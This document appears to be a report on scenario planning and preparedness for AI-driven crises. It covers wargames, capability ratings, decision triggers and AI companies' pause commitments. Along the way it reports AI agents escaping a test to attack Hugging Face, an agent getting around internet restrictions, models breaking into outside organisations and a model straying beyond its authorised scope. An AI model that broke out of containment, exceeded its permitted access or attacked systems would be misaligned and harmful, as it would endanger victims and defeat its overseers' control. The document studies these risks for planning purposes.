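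In the years after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials also drew up a standing set of 15 National Planning Scenarios. Twelve were about terrorism, and the other three were a major hurricane, an earthquake and a flu pandemic. Mengesha and colleagues explain that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities the government should have towards terrorist threats, at the expense of others. The set's poor balance also carried over into the allocation of resources.

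This did less harm than you might expect from the numbers, because some responses work for several causes. After a chlorine tank explodes, hospitals treat much the same injuries whether a terrorist or a faulty valve caused it. But the cause matters a great deal for prevention and for deciding which agency is in charge.

It was also reasonable to take terrorism more seriously after the attacks, since they showed what terrorists were able and willing to do. But a recent event can change planners' minds about much more than it gives evidence for. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports lab and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduate students. Showing people real but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. News coverage after a large attack, or after the release of a model like Claude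 Mythos Preview, could easily have a similar effect.

Giving people both a good and a bad scenario doesn't always help. In an experiment on product demand, people who received a best-case and a worst-case scenario made less accurate forecasts and worse production decisions than people who saw only past sales. They seemed to focus on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and to discount the other.

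Mengesha and colleagues suggest a more mechanical safeguard for AI scenarios. Before writing, planners choose a few yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and then find a scenario for every combination. Three features give 2³ = 8 scenarios for each type of threat, and half of these must involve unintended harm, whatever is in the news. Under this rule, the American planners couldn't have made 12 of their 15 scenarios about deliberate attacks. The choice of features can still be biased, but other people can see it and object.

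### Comparing the two approaches

The table is a judgement based on these cases and on the AI examples from earlier sections.

| | Standing set | Event-driven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to produce, but ready on the day of the event | Weeks or months after the event |
| Breadth | Usually several different dangers | Usually one danger, in a few versions |
| Fit to the actual threat | Often right about the type of threat and wrong about important details | Good for the event that has just happened, unproven for the next one |
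| Attention from decision-makers | Often low until something happens | High at first |
| Bias towards the last event | Lower, but a recent shock can shape the whole set | High |
| Ageing | Gets out of date unless somebody keeps revising it | Also gets out of date, sometimes within months |

Scenarios written after an event seem faster to produce, but the two cases here are hard to compare. The first UK set of AI scenarios was begun in 2023 and not published until April 2025, while the Bank of England finished its cyber scenarios 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, most of the delay to the UK set came from publishing it rather than writing it. The set also covered AI across the whole of government, whereas the Bank covered one danger in one industry and had a head start.

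The more useful measure for a planner is the time from the event to a decision. A department that already had a suitable scenario could have tested its plans on 7 April, the day of the announcement. The Bank's scenarios weren't available until July.

It is less certain that the scenario would have been suitable. The first UK set covered the general danger quite well, but its lowest level of AI capability was soon out of date, whereas the Bank could take into account what Mythos Preview had just shown. Shell also foresaw the kind of crisis but got the price wrong, and British health officials planned for a pandemic caused by a different virus.

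Some of these errors matter more than others. If oil costs $11 instead of $6, a company that has planned to use less oil is still doing the right thing, but not enough of it. If a virus spreads before people feel ill, a plan that relies on isolating people with symptoms may fail completely. Planners should therefore identify which details of a scenario their plan depends on and vary those. For example, the hospital group's faster patching works whether the attacker is a human hacker or an AI agent, but it does little if the attacker enters through a stolen password.

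Scenarios written after an event get more attention than those written in advance. Wack's first presentation in June 1971 had little effect, and the Hurricane Pam exercise didn't lead officials to finish their plans. Within six weeks of Mythos Preview, however, British authorities were telling the boards of financial firms that they needed to understand the danger. This fits Healey and Hodgkinson's simulation, in which past success made players less responsive to scenarios. But people focus on the danger they have just seen. At the Bank, for example, work on cyberattacks has moved well ahead of work on job losses.

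Both kinds of scenario become outdated. Flu stayed at the top of the UK's risk register for twelve years, which made it easy to keep refining a plan for the wrong disease. AI had changed within four months of the Bank's July scenarios. An organisation that writes scenarios only after events relies on a new event to prompt an update in time.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of timing, because the organisations differed in many other ways. A worked example can still show what the answer depends on. Suppose the hospital group needs a measure whose design depends on the scenario. As before, it takes 15 days to notice a signal, 40 to decide (or 5 with a trigger agreed in advance) and 80 to put the measure in place. Suppose also that writing a new scenario takes 30 days, an invented figure.

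If the group has a prepared scenario that fits, it needs 15 + 5 + 80 = 100 days. If it has none, or immediately realises that the one it has doesn't fit, it needs 15 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 165 days. The worst outcome is that the group finds out the prepared scenario doesn't fit only after putting the wrong measure in place. It then has to write a new scenario, decide and start again, for a total of 100 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 250 days.

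A prepared scenario saves 65 days if it fits and adds 85 if the group discovers too late that it doesn't. If these are the only two outcomes, the scenario has to fit at least 57% of the time (85/150) to save time on average. The group can lower that figure by checking early whether the event resembles the scenario. British officials needed to make this kind of check in early 2020, when evidence began to appear that people without symptoms could spread the coronavirus.

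An average isn't much use if there is a deadline, though. The previous section estimated that criminals might get an open-weight equivalent of a new closed model after 122 to 214 days:

| Situation | Days needed | With 122 days' warning | With 214 days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared scenario fits | 100 | In time | In time |
| No prepared scenario, or the group sees at once that it doesn't fit | 165 | 43 days late | In time |
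| Prepared scenario doesn't fit, and the group finds out late | 250 | 128 days late | 36 days late |

The group needs to have the right scenario prepared beforehand if it has four months' warning, but with seven months it has time to wait for the event and write a scenario that fits. The greater danger then is following an old plan for too long.

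## What can be prepared when the warning is short?

The hospital group needs 80 days just to set up its new patching routine, so it can speed up patching in time with four months' warning, provided it already has a scenario that fits, but not with two weeks' warning. A stolen model, or a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a test, might give it even less time. The group would then depend on what it had already decided, such as who may disconnect the records system at night, where the clean copy of the data is kept, and how sure managers need to be before they act. Governments have the same problem, with far more people to coordinate.

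### Rehearsing the day after

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports that it has run hundreds of "Day After" games, in which players face a crisis that has already begun. In one common version, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency, and recommend a response. RAND uses the name Infinite Potential for both the game platform and its series of reports on the games.

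The game closest to the hospital group's worries is Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* (2026), a newsletter article about RAND's report, lists the players as RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that analyses, writes and repairs software. American spies start to lose their longstanding access to Chinese networks because someone is patching the flaws at unprecedented speed. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecoms companies. Others cripple Taiwan's systems just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive.

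The players got stuck on who was responsible. The Chinese state might have ordered the attacks, its AI might have escaped its operators' control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion. Each explanation calls for a different response. Sabotaging LING MAO might deter a hostile government. If the system is out of control, its operators are probably best placed to stop it, and Washington would want to talk to them. If somebody else is behind the attacks, retaliation would start a conflict with the wrong country.

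Many players wanted to act anyway. They argued for sabotaging the system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several saw the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. The players also didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed.

RAND built some of this deadlock into the game by making the evidence inconclusive, so the deadlock is weak evidence of how hard a real attack would be to trace. The readiness to escalate is more informative because nothing in the story forced it, although people may be bolder in a game than with real lives at stake. The most useful finding may be that a government can learn before a crisis, and at little cost, what its own country's AI companies have built.

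Other games ran into similar trouble. In RAND's seven Societal Warfare games, China stirs up American anger about AI and job losses before attacking AI infrastructure. The *Infinite Potential* report on these games describes players who couldn't identify the culprit and agree on a response soon enough. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. In the Two Moonshots game, recommendations depended on how much time the players thought they had (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants in total, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic.

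*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar games in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The second round introduced a rival open-weight model, which took away much of the government's leverage. A minister can press one company to switch off a dangerous service, but this doesn't help once people can download something like it.

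In a scripted exercise, the opponent can't adapt to what the players do. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes a game in which an AI agent played Beijing. The agent began by disrupting the contractors who move supplies for the US military. While the American side defended a broad range of systems, the agent tried to corrupt the data in the undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. The hospital group could practice against an adaptive opponent too, by letting a security specialist choose the attacker's next move during the exercise.

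A ready-made game can also save time after an event. On 7 May 2026, 30 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, RAND and Sunnylands, a retreat centre in California, hosted senior officials from six federal agencies, congressional staff and leaders from AI labs for a programme that included a "cyber surprise" exercise. The Bank of England took 80 days after the same announcement to finish new scenarios. RAND had probably arranged the retreat earlier, so the timing was partly luck. RAND's 2025 scenario had the right type of danger but the wrong source, since Mythos Preview came from an American company that announced it openly.

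### A day in Ottawa

The Canadian government used discussion rather than role play. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers chose three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many leading developers there are and how far apart they are. Participants considered five futures for 2030, some involving artificial superintelligence (ASI), and discussed what each would mean for national security and how governments should respond.

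| Future in 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI stalls near its current level, with better control | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society is vulnerable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Two or more actors have a controllable ASI | War between AI powers | International cooperation to reduce conflict |
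| One actor has a controllable ASI | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that ASI serves humanity |
| Nobody can control an ASI | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

The answer to each of the three most extreme futures is international cooperation, which Canada can't bring about alone. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the United States and China won't cooperate yet, other governments should prepare agreements that the two could join later. That is sensible but slow, and they also warn that AGI or ASI could be as little as one to two years away.

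The Ottawa report also recommends that governments promote AI adoption but limit it in areas such as nuclear missile launch and critical infrastructure, or once the share of automated tasks passes some threshold. It leaves open the difficult choice of what that threshold should be. Scenario discussions usually stop here, because participants can agree that a limit should exist without agreeing on a number.

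Rehearsal takes little time. RAND's economic games usually took two hours with 10 to 16 players, so a similar game with a dozen hospital managers would take 24 hours of their combined time, plus preparation. It can reveal that the lawyer and the head of IT each expect the other to call the regulator. But a game can only show that a group lacked a plan, not that having one would have prevented the damage. Louisiana's officials also learned from the Hurricane Pam exercise that rehearsing achieves little without follow-up.

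### Capabilities that serve in many crises

Players in Cyber Surprise repeatedly asked for playbooks, but the government can use a playbook only if it has the means to carry it out. Mengesha and colleagues try to work out which capabilities it should acquire when nobody knows which crisis is coming. They borrow their approach from defence planning. They define a response capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to a running AI service, and ask how many different crises each capability would help with.

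They cover four types of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-related cyberattacks. Each type has eight scenarios, based on the yes-or-no features described in the previous section. For cyber threats, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, and whether the AI takes the decisive step itself or a person approves it. The examples below are invented, except for the attack on Hugging Face.

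| Intended? | Access | Decisive step | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Concentrated | AI | A state gives its best system a goal and lets it choose the targets |
| Yes | Concentrated | Person | An officer approves each attack that the system proposes |
| Yes | Diffuse | AI | Criminals release self-directed agents based on an open-weight model |
| Yes | Diffuse | Person | Criminals use an open-weight model to find flaws, then break into hospitals themselves |
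| No | Concentrated | AI | A developer's agents get out of a test, as at Hugging Face |
| No | Concentrated | Person | Staff at a major supplier approve a faulty AI-written update for every customer |
| No | Diffuse | AI | Agents at hundreds of firms misread the same alert and shut systems down |
| No | Diffuse | Person | Volunteers add the same faulty AI-written repair to thousands of programs |

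A hospital group that had considered only criminals would have missed the scenarios in the bottom half of the table. Where several scenarios fit a combination, Mengesha and colleagues use the most severe. Four threat types with eight scenarios each should give 32, but they report 28 in one part of their paper and 29 in another.

Each capability then goes through three yes-or-no gates. It is applicable if the scenario creates a need for it, deployable if a competent government could improvise it in time without specific preparation, and necessary if the response would fail without it and no realistic substitute exists. Raters also score its effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) and its side effects from 1 (requires only money and effort) to 3 (severe or lasting harm to others).

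As an example, take the power to cut off a running AI service. Suppose that a developer's agents leave a test on Monday morning and enter a hospital's records that evening. The hospital notices on Tuesday, the developer confirms on Wednesday that the agents are its own, and by Friday they have reached twenty hospitals. (The story and the ratings are invented.)

A rater first decides when the government could use the power. The method requires that the power is needed, that the government would know it should act and agree to do so, and that it can reach the target. All three conditions hold on Wednesday. Cutting off the service then would spare most of the twenty hospitals, so she rates effectiveness 3. The power is necessary if the developer hesitates but hardly necessary if the developer stops the agents itself, so she has to record which she assumes, in this case that it hesitates. Other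 hospitals would lose the same service, which they use for ordinary care, so she rates side effects 2. The power is probably not deployable without preparation, because officials would have to find the right agency and a legal basis by Thursday.

A government can then apply whichever decision rule suits its priorities:

| Rule | A capability counts if it is | Cutting off the service |
|---|---|---|
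| No regret | Applicable, effectiveness at least 2, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Decisive only | Effectiveness 3, side effects at most 2 | Yes |
| Do no harm | Effectiveness at least 2, side effects 1 | No |
| Load-bearing | Necessary, effectiveness at least 2 | Yes |
| Worst case | Load-bearing, in a scenario that threatens human existence | No |

The rater repeats this for every scenario, and the capability's score under a rule is the share of scenarios in which it counts. The power to cut off a service, for example, doesn't count in a scenario where criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers, because there is no service to cut off. In the pilot, Mengesha and colleagues found that powers to contain a deployed system were decisive in 32% of scenarios, the highest share of any capability they rated. Mobilising institutions, which mostly means getting the right bodies to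 work together, was decisive in only 4%, but it and joint action by several countries ranked near the top under nearly every other rule.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full set would need ratings for 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario (65 × 28), with several judgements for each pair and preferably several raters. The team treats the ranking as tentative, but finds it promising that most rules give nearly the same order, because a government could then act before agreeing on how much risk to accept. However, some of this agreement comes from the way the rules are calculated. All five require an effectiveness of at least 2, so a capability that raters consider useful in many scenarios will tend to do well under most of them.

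The finding about improvisation seems more robust because it is so lopsided. In most cases, governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap was largest for loss of control, where 62% of ratings were for a capability that the government would need and couldn't improvise, compared with 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies can do part of the work. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so having only 11 of those 12 might not be enough.

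The easiest preparations are organisational. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking which contacts with AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators already exist. They cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, showing that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, although the networks would have been much more useful if they had already existed. The hospital group can agree in an afternoon who will call the supplier, the regulator and the other hospitals that share the records system.

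The same paper criticises Britain's planning. The National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public risk register, requires a likelihood estimate for each risk. It leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those expected less than about once in 100,000 years. The government also treats AI as a chronic problem instead of a possible sudden crisis. The two-year limit matters less for AI than for sea level, since AI can change a great deal in two years. Requiring a likelihood estimate is the more serious weakness, because experts disagree so much about AI that officials could defend almost any number.

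In their view, the UK's *AI Scenarios 2030* has the opposite fault. It describes a wide range of possible worlds but focuses less on what the government would need to be able to do in them. That is fair, although the Government Office for Science meant departments to work this out themselves. The two approaches fit together reasonably well. In a first check, every scenario in the library could happen in at least two of the five UK futures. Most fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, so an official who expects slow progress will find the library less persuasive.

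Britain could build on its National Capabilities Assessment, which already tests what the government can do in an emergency and covered 23 response capabilities in its 2026 round. But no public body is responsible for working out which capabilities are needed for AI. The method also doesn't tell a government when to spend money on them, which is an acknowledged limitation.

### Deciding in advance when to act

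Flood planners on the Thames have worked on the question of timing for longer. In 2012 the Environment Agency published its Thames Estuary 2100 plan to protect London and the surrounding floodplain. The agency planned for about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise this century, but couldn't rule out a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case immediately would have been very expensive and perhaps unnecessary. So the agency worked out several sequences of measures, starting with repairs and higher walls and leading, if needed, to a new barrier.

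The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. To set a decision date, it estimates when the existing defences will no longer be enough and subtracts the time needed to plan and build the next ones. The plan now calls for a decision on the long-term replacement by 2040, so that the replacement can be working by 2070. If the sea rises faster, the decision comes earlier. In its 2023 update of the plan, the agency moved the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

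A trigger needs to be chosen with some thought. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in a normal year, and most of those closures were to make room for water coming down the river after heavy rain. A planner who watched only the number of closures might have concluded that the sea was rising alarmingly.

The hospital group can calculate its own decision date in the same way. Criminals could have had an equivalent of Mythos Preview from 7 August 2026, according to estimates of how fast open-weight models catch up. Faster patching takes 80 days to set up, so the board had to decide by 19 May, six weeks after Anthropic's announcement. After that date it should have stopped debating faster patching and turned to something quicker, such as taking the records system off the internet. Unlike the hospital group, the Environment Agency has time to commission another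 study, because London has decades between a decision and a flood.

### How sure is sure enough?

Meteorologists have a simple rule for acting on an uncertain warning. If a measure costs C and would avoid a loss of L, the expected saving is the probability of the event times L. Acting pays when that exceeds the cost:

*act if probability > C ÷ L*

This is the break-even calculation from the duplicate records system, which cost £10 million and would save £30 million, so it made sense above 33%. Other measures have different thresholds. Suppose that taking the records offline for a weekend costs £0.5 million and avoids £4 million of damage, and that three months of emergency patching costs £1 million and avoids £5 million. The group should take the records offline above 12.5% and begin emergency patching above 20%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

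Suppose there is a 10% chance in any quarter that criminals will get a dangerous new model and use it against hospitals. The group watches a signal that goes off before 80% of such attacks, but also in 20% of the quarters when no attack is coming. In 100 quarters, the signal goes off before 8 of the 10 attacks and in 18 of the 90 quiet quarters. Only 8 of the 26 alarms are followed by an attack, so the chance of an attack after an alarm is about 31%.

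The figure is much lower than most people would expect from a signal that catches 80% of attacks, because quarters without an attack are so common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than real ones.

At 31%, the group should take the records offline and begin emergency patching, but it shouldn't build the duplicate system. The signal is still well worth having, even though more than two in three alarms are false. Over 100 quarters, the group would spend £26 million on emergency patching and avoid £40 million of damage. Patching in every quarter would cost £100 million and avoid only £50 million.

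A second signal can justify the duplicate system. If it is equally accurate and independent of the first, it will confirm 6.4 of the 8 genuine alarms and 3.6 of the 18 false ones, which raises the probability that a confirmed alarm is genuine to 64%. But AI signals are rarely independent. Two news reports about one model, or two tests from the same institute, may share a mistake.

Short warning makes the rule stricter for slow measures, because L includes only the damage that a measure can still prevent. If half the damage occurs before the duplicate system is ready, the system prevents £15 million of damage instead of £30 million, and the threshold rises from 33% to 67%, so even two alarms would not be enough. This is a good reason to attach triggers mainly to measures that take effect quickly, and to decide on slow ones without waiting for an alarm.

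The 80% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate are uncertain. Weather forecasters can estimate such rates from thousands of days, but there have been too few AI shocks to do the same. The group can at least check whether its decision depends on these rates. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, the probability after an alarm falls to 23%, which is still high enough to justify emergency patching. If it is 40%, the probability is about 18% and the group should wait.

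An alarm also needs a response agreed in advance. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face peaked, the staff on call had to decide for themselves whether to stop the test, and they let it continue. Under a rule to stop first and investigate afterwards, OpenAI would have lost some computing time. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on 26 economic and civil-society games proposes a preset response to job losses, in which legislators would authorise emergency spending beforehand and it would start once displacement crossed a threshold.

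### Triggers that AI companies set for themselves

AI companies have used triggers for several years under the name of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of danger, the company promises to take stated measures. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a High and a Critical level for hacking. Roughly speaking, a model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and reached Critical seven months later. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026), together with reports by Reuters, Axios and the Press Trust of India, gives this sequence:

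| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Contained them, and later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | It could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 1 September | Astra had reached Critical | Began a limited release two days later, with the full hacking skills reserved for a small group of testers |
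| 20 September | An agent in training had got around internet restrictions | Stopped that run, and by 25 September paused other tool-using work with its most capable models |

The trigger worked to some extent. On 7 August, OpenAI acted on a mere possibility, as the cost-loss rule would recommend when the potential damage is large. But after confirming that Astra was at the Critical level, the company still released it, with restrictions. OpenAI's broadest pause came after an agent had misbehaved, but the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites, so outsiders can't be entirely sure what triggered it.

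OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters report that cites The Wall Street Journal. This was closer to what people want from a trigger, because OpenAI acted on a test result before release.

Anthropic had gone further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, pledging to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. The company dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new condition instead depends on whether rivals take measures that others can verify. In both accounts, a pause now depends on what other companies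 do as well as on how dangerous the model is.

A reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while its less careful rivals carry on. But the company could have considered this argument before making the pledge, and outsiders who had relied on it in their plans had no way to enforce it.

Removing the pledge didn't stop Anthropic from pausing, either. In August it halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after its models had broken into outside organisations. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a company with duties to its shareholders cannot bear such costs alone. That claim now looks too strong, because both companies accepted costly pauses in 2026. But they mostly paused after something had gone wrong, which is too late to protect the people affected.

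A hospital group or a government can use a company's announcement about a threshold as a signpost for its own measures, but shouldn't treat the threshold as a guarantee that the company will stop. On 7 August, OpenAI said publicly that a model might be able to break into well-defended systems. Governments have so far tied few actions to such statements. Mengesha and colleagues add that published thresholds differ a good deal between companies and that nobody outside a company can reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. A government that wants to rely on these thresholds would need its own evaluators, the legal power to demand access, and an official with the authority to act on the results.

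### Revising the scenarios after a signpost

A signpost that points to one future also affects the other scenarios in the set. Suppose a health department has been using the UK scenarios, and in January an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at finding software flaws. The department should carry out the agreed action, telling hospitals to switch to emergency patching, before revising the scenarios. Writing scenarios can take weeks, and the measure cost little enough to justify without new ones.

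In the first few days, somebody should compare the event with the closest scenario on the details that the plan depends on. In Open Frontier, attackers have capable open-weight models, which matches the event. But if the plan also depends on attackers needing skilled people to run each attack, and the new model removes that need, the plan may fail in the same way as a flu plan in a coronavirus pandemic. Finding this out early would save the hospital group most of the 85 days it can lose by using the wrong scenario.

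The department should then reconsider the combinations of features that it or the Government Office for Science previously dropped, such as a very powerful model that anyone can download, and check whether the reasons for dropping them still hold. Officials should leave the scenarios about other dangers unchanged, even if most people want to discuss hacking. A fixed grid of features makes this easier, because officials can replace the example in one cell and keep the other seven.

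Once open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview, that signpost can give no further warning, and the department needs to choose another, perhaps the first attack that an AI agent carries out without supervision. The department should also record whether each alarm turned out to be genuine. After a few years, officials could use these records to estimate the false-alarm rate instead of guessing it.

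They also need a date for the next review in case no signpost triggers one. The American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of government capabilities long after the threats had changed, and Mengesha and colleagues warn that a set of AI scenarios could become outdated in the same way. Several of the appliedAI Institute's signals went out of date even though it had promised reviews after certain events. The Thames plan gets a full review every ten years. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, then even with yearly reviews, AI systems would be able to do tasks eight times as long at each review as at the one before.
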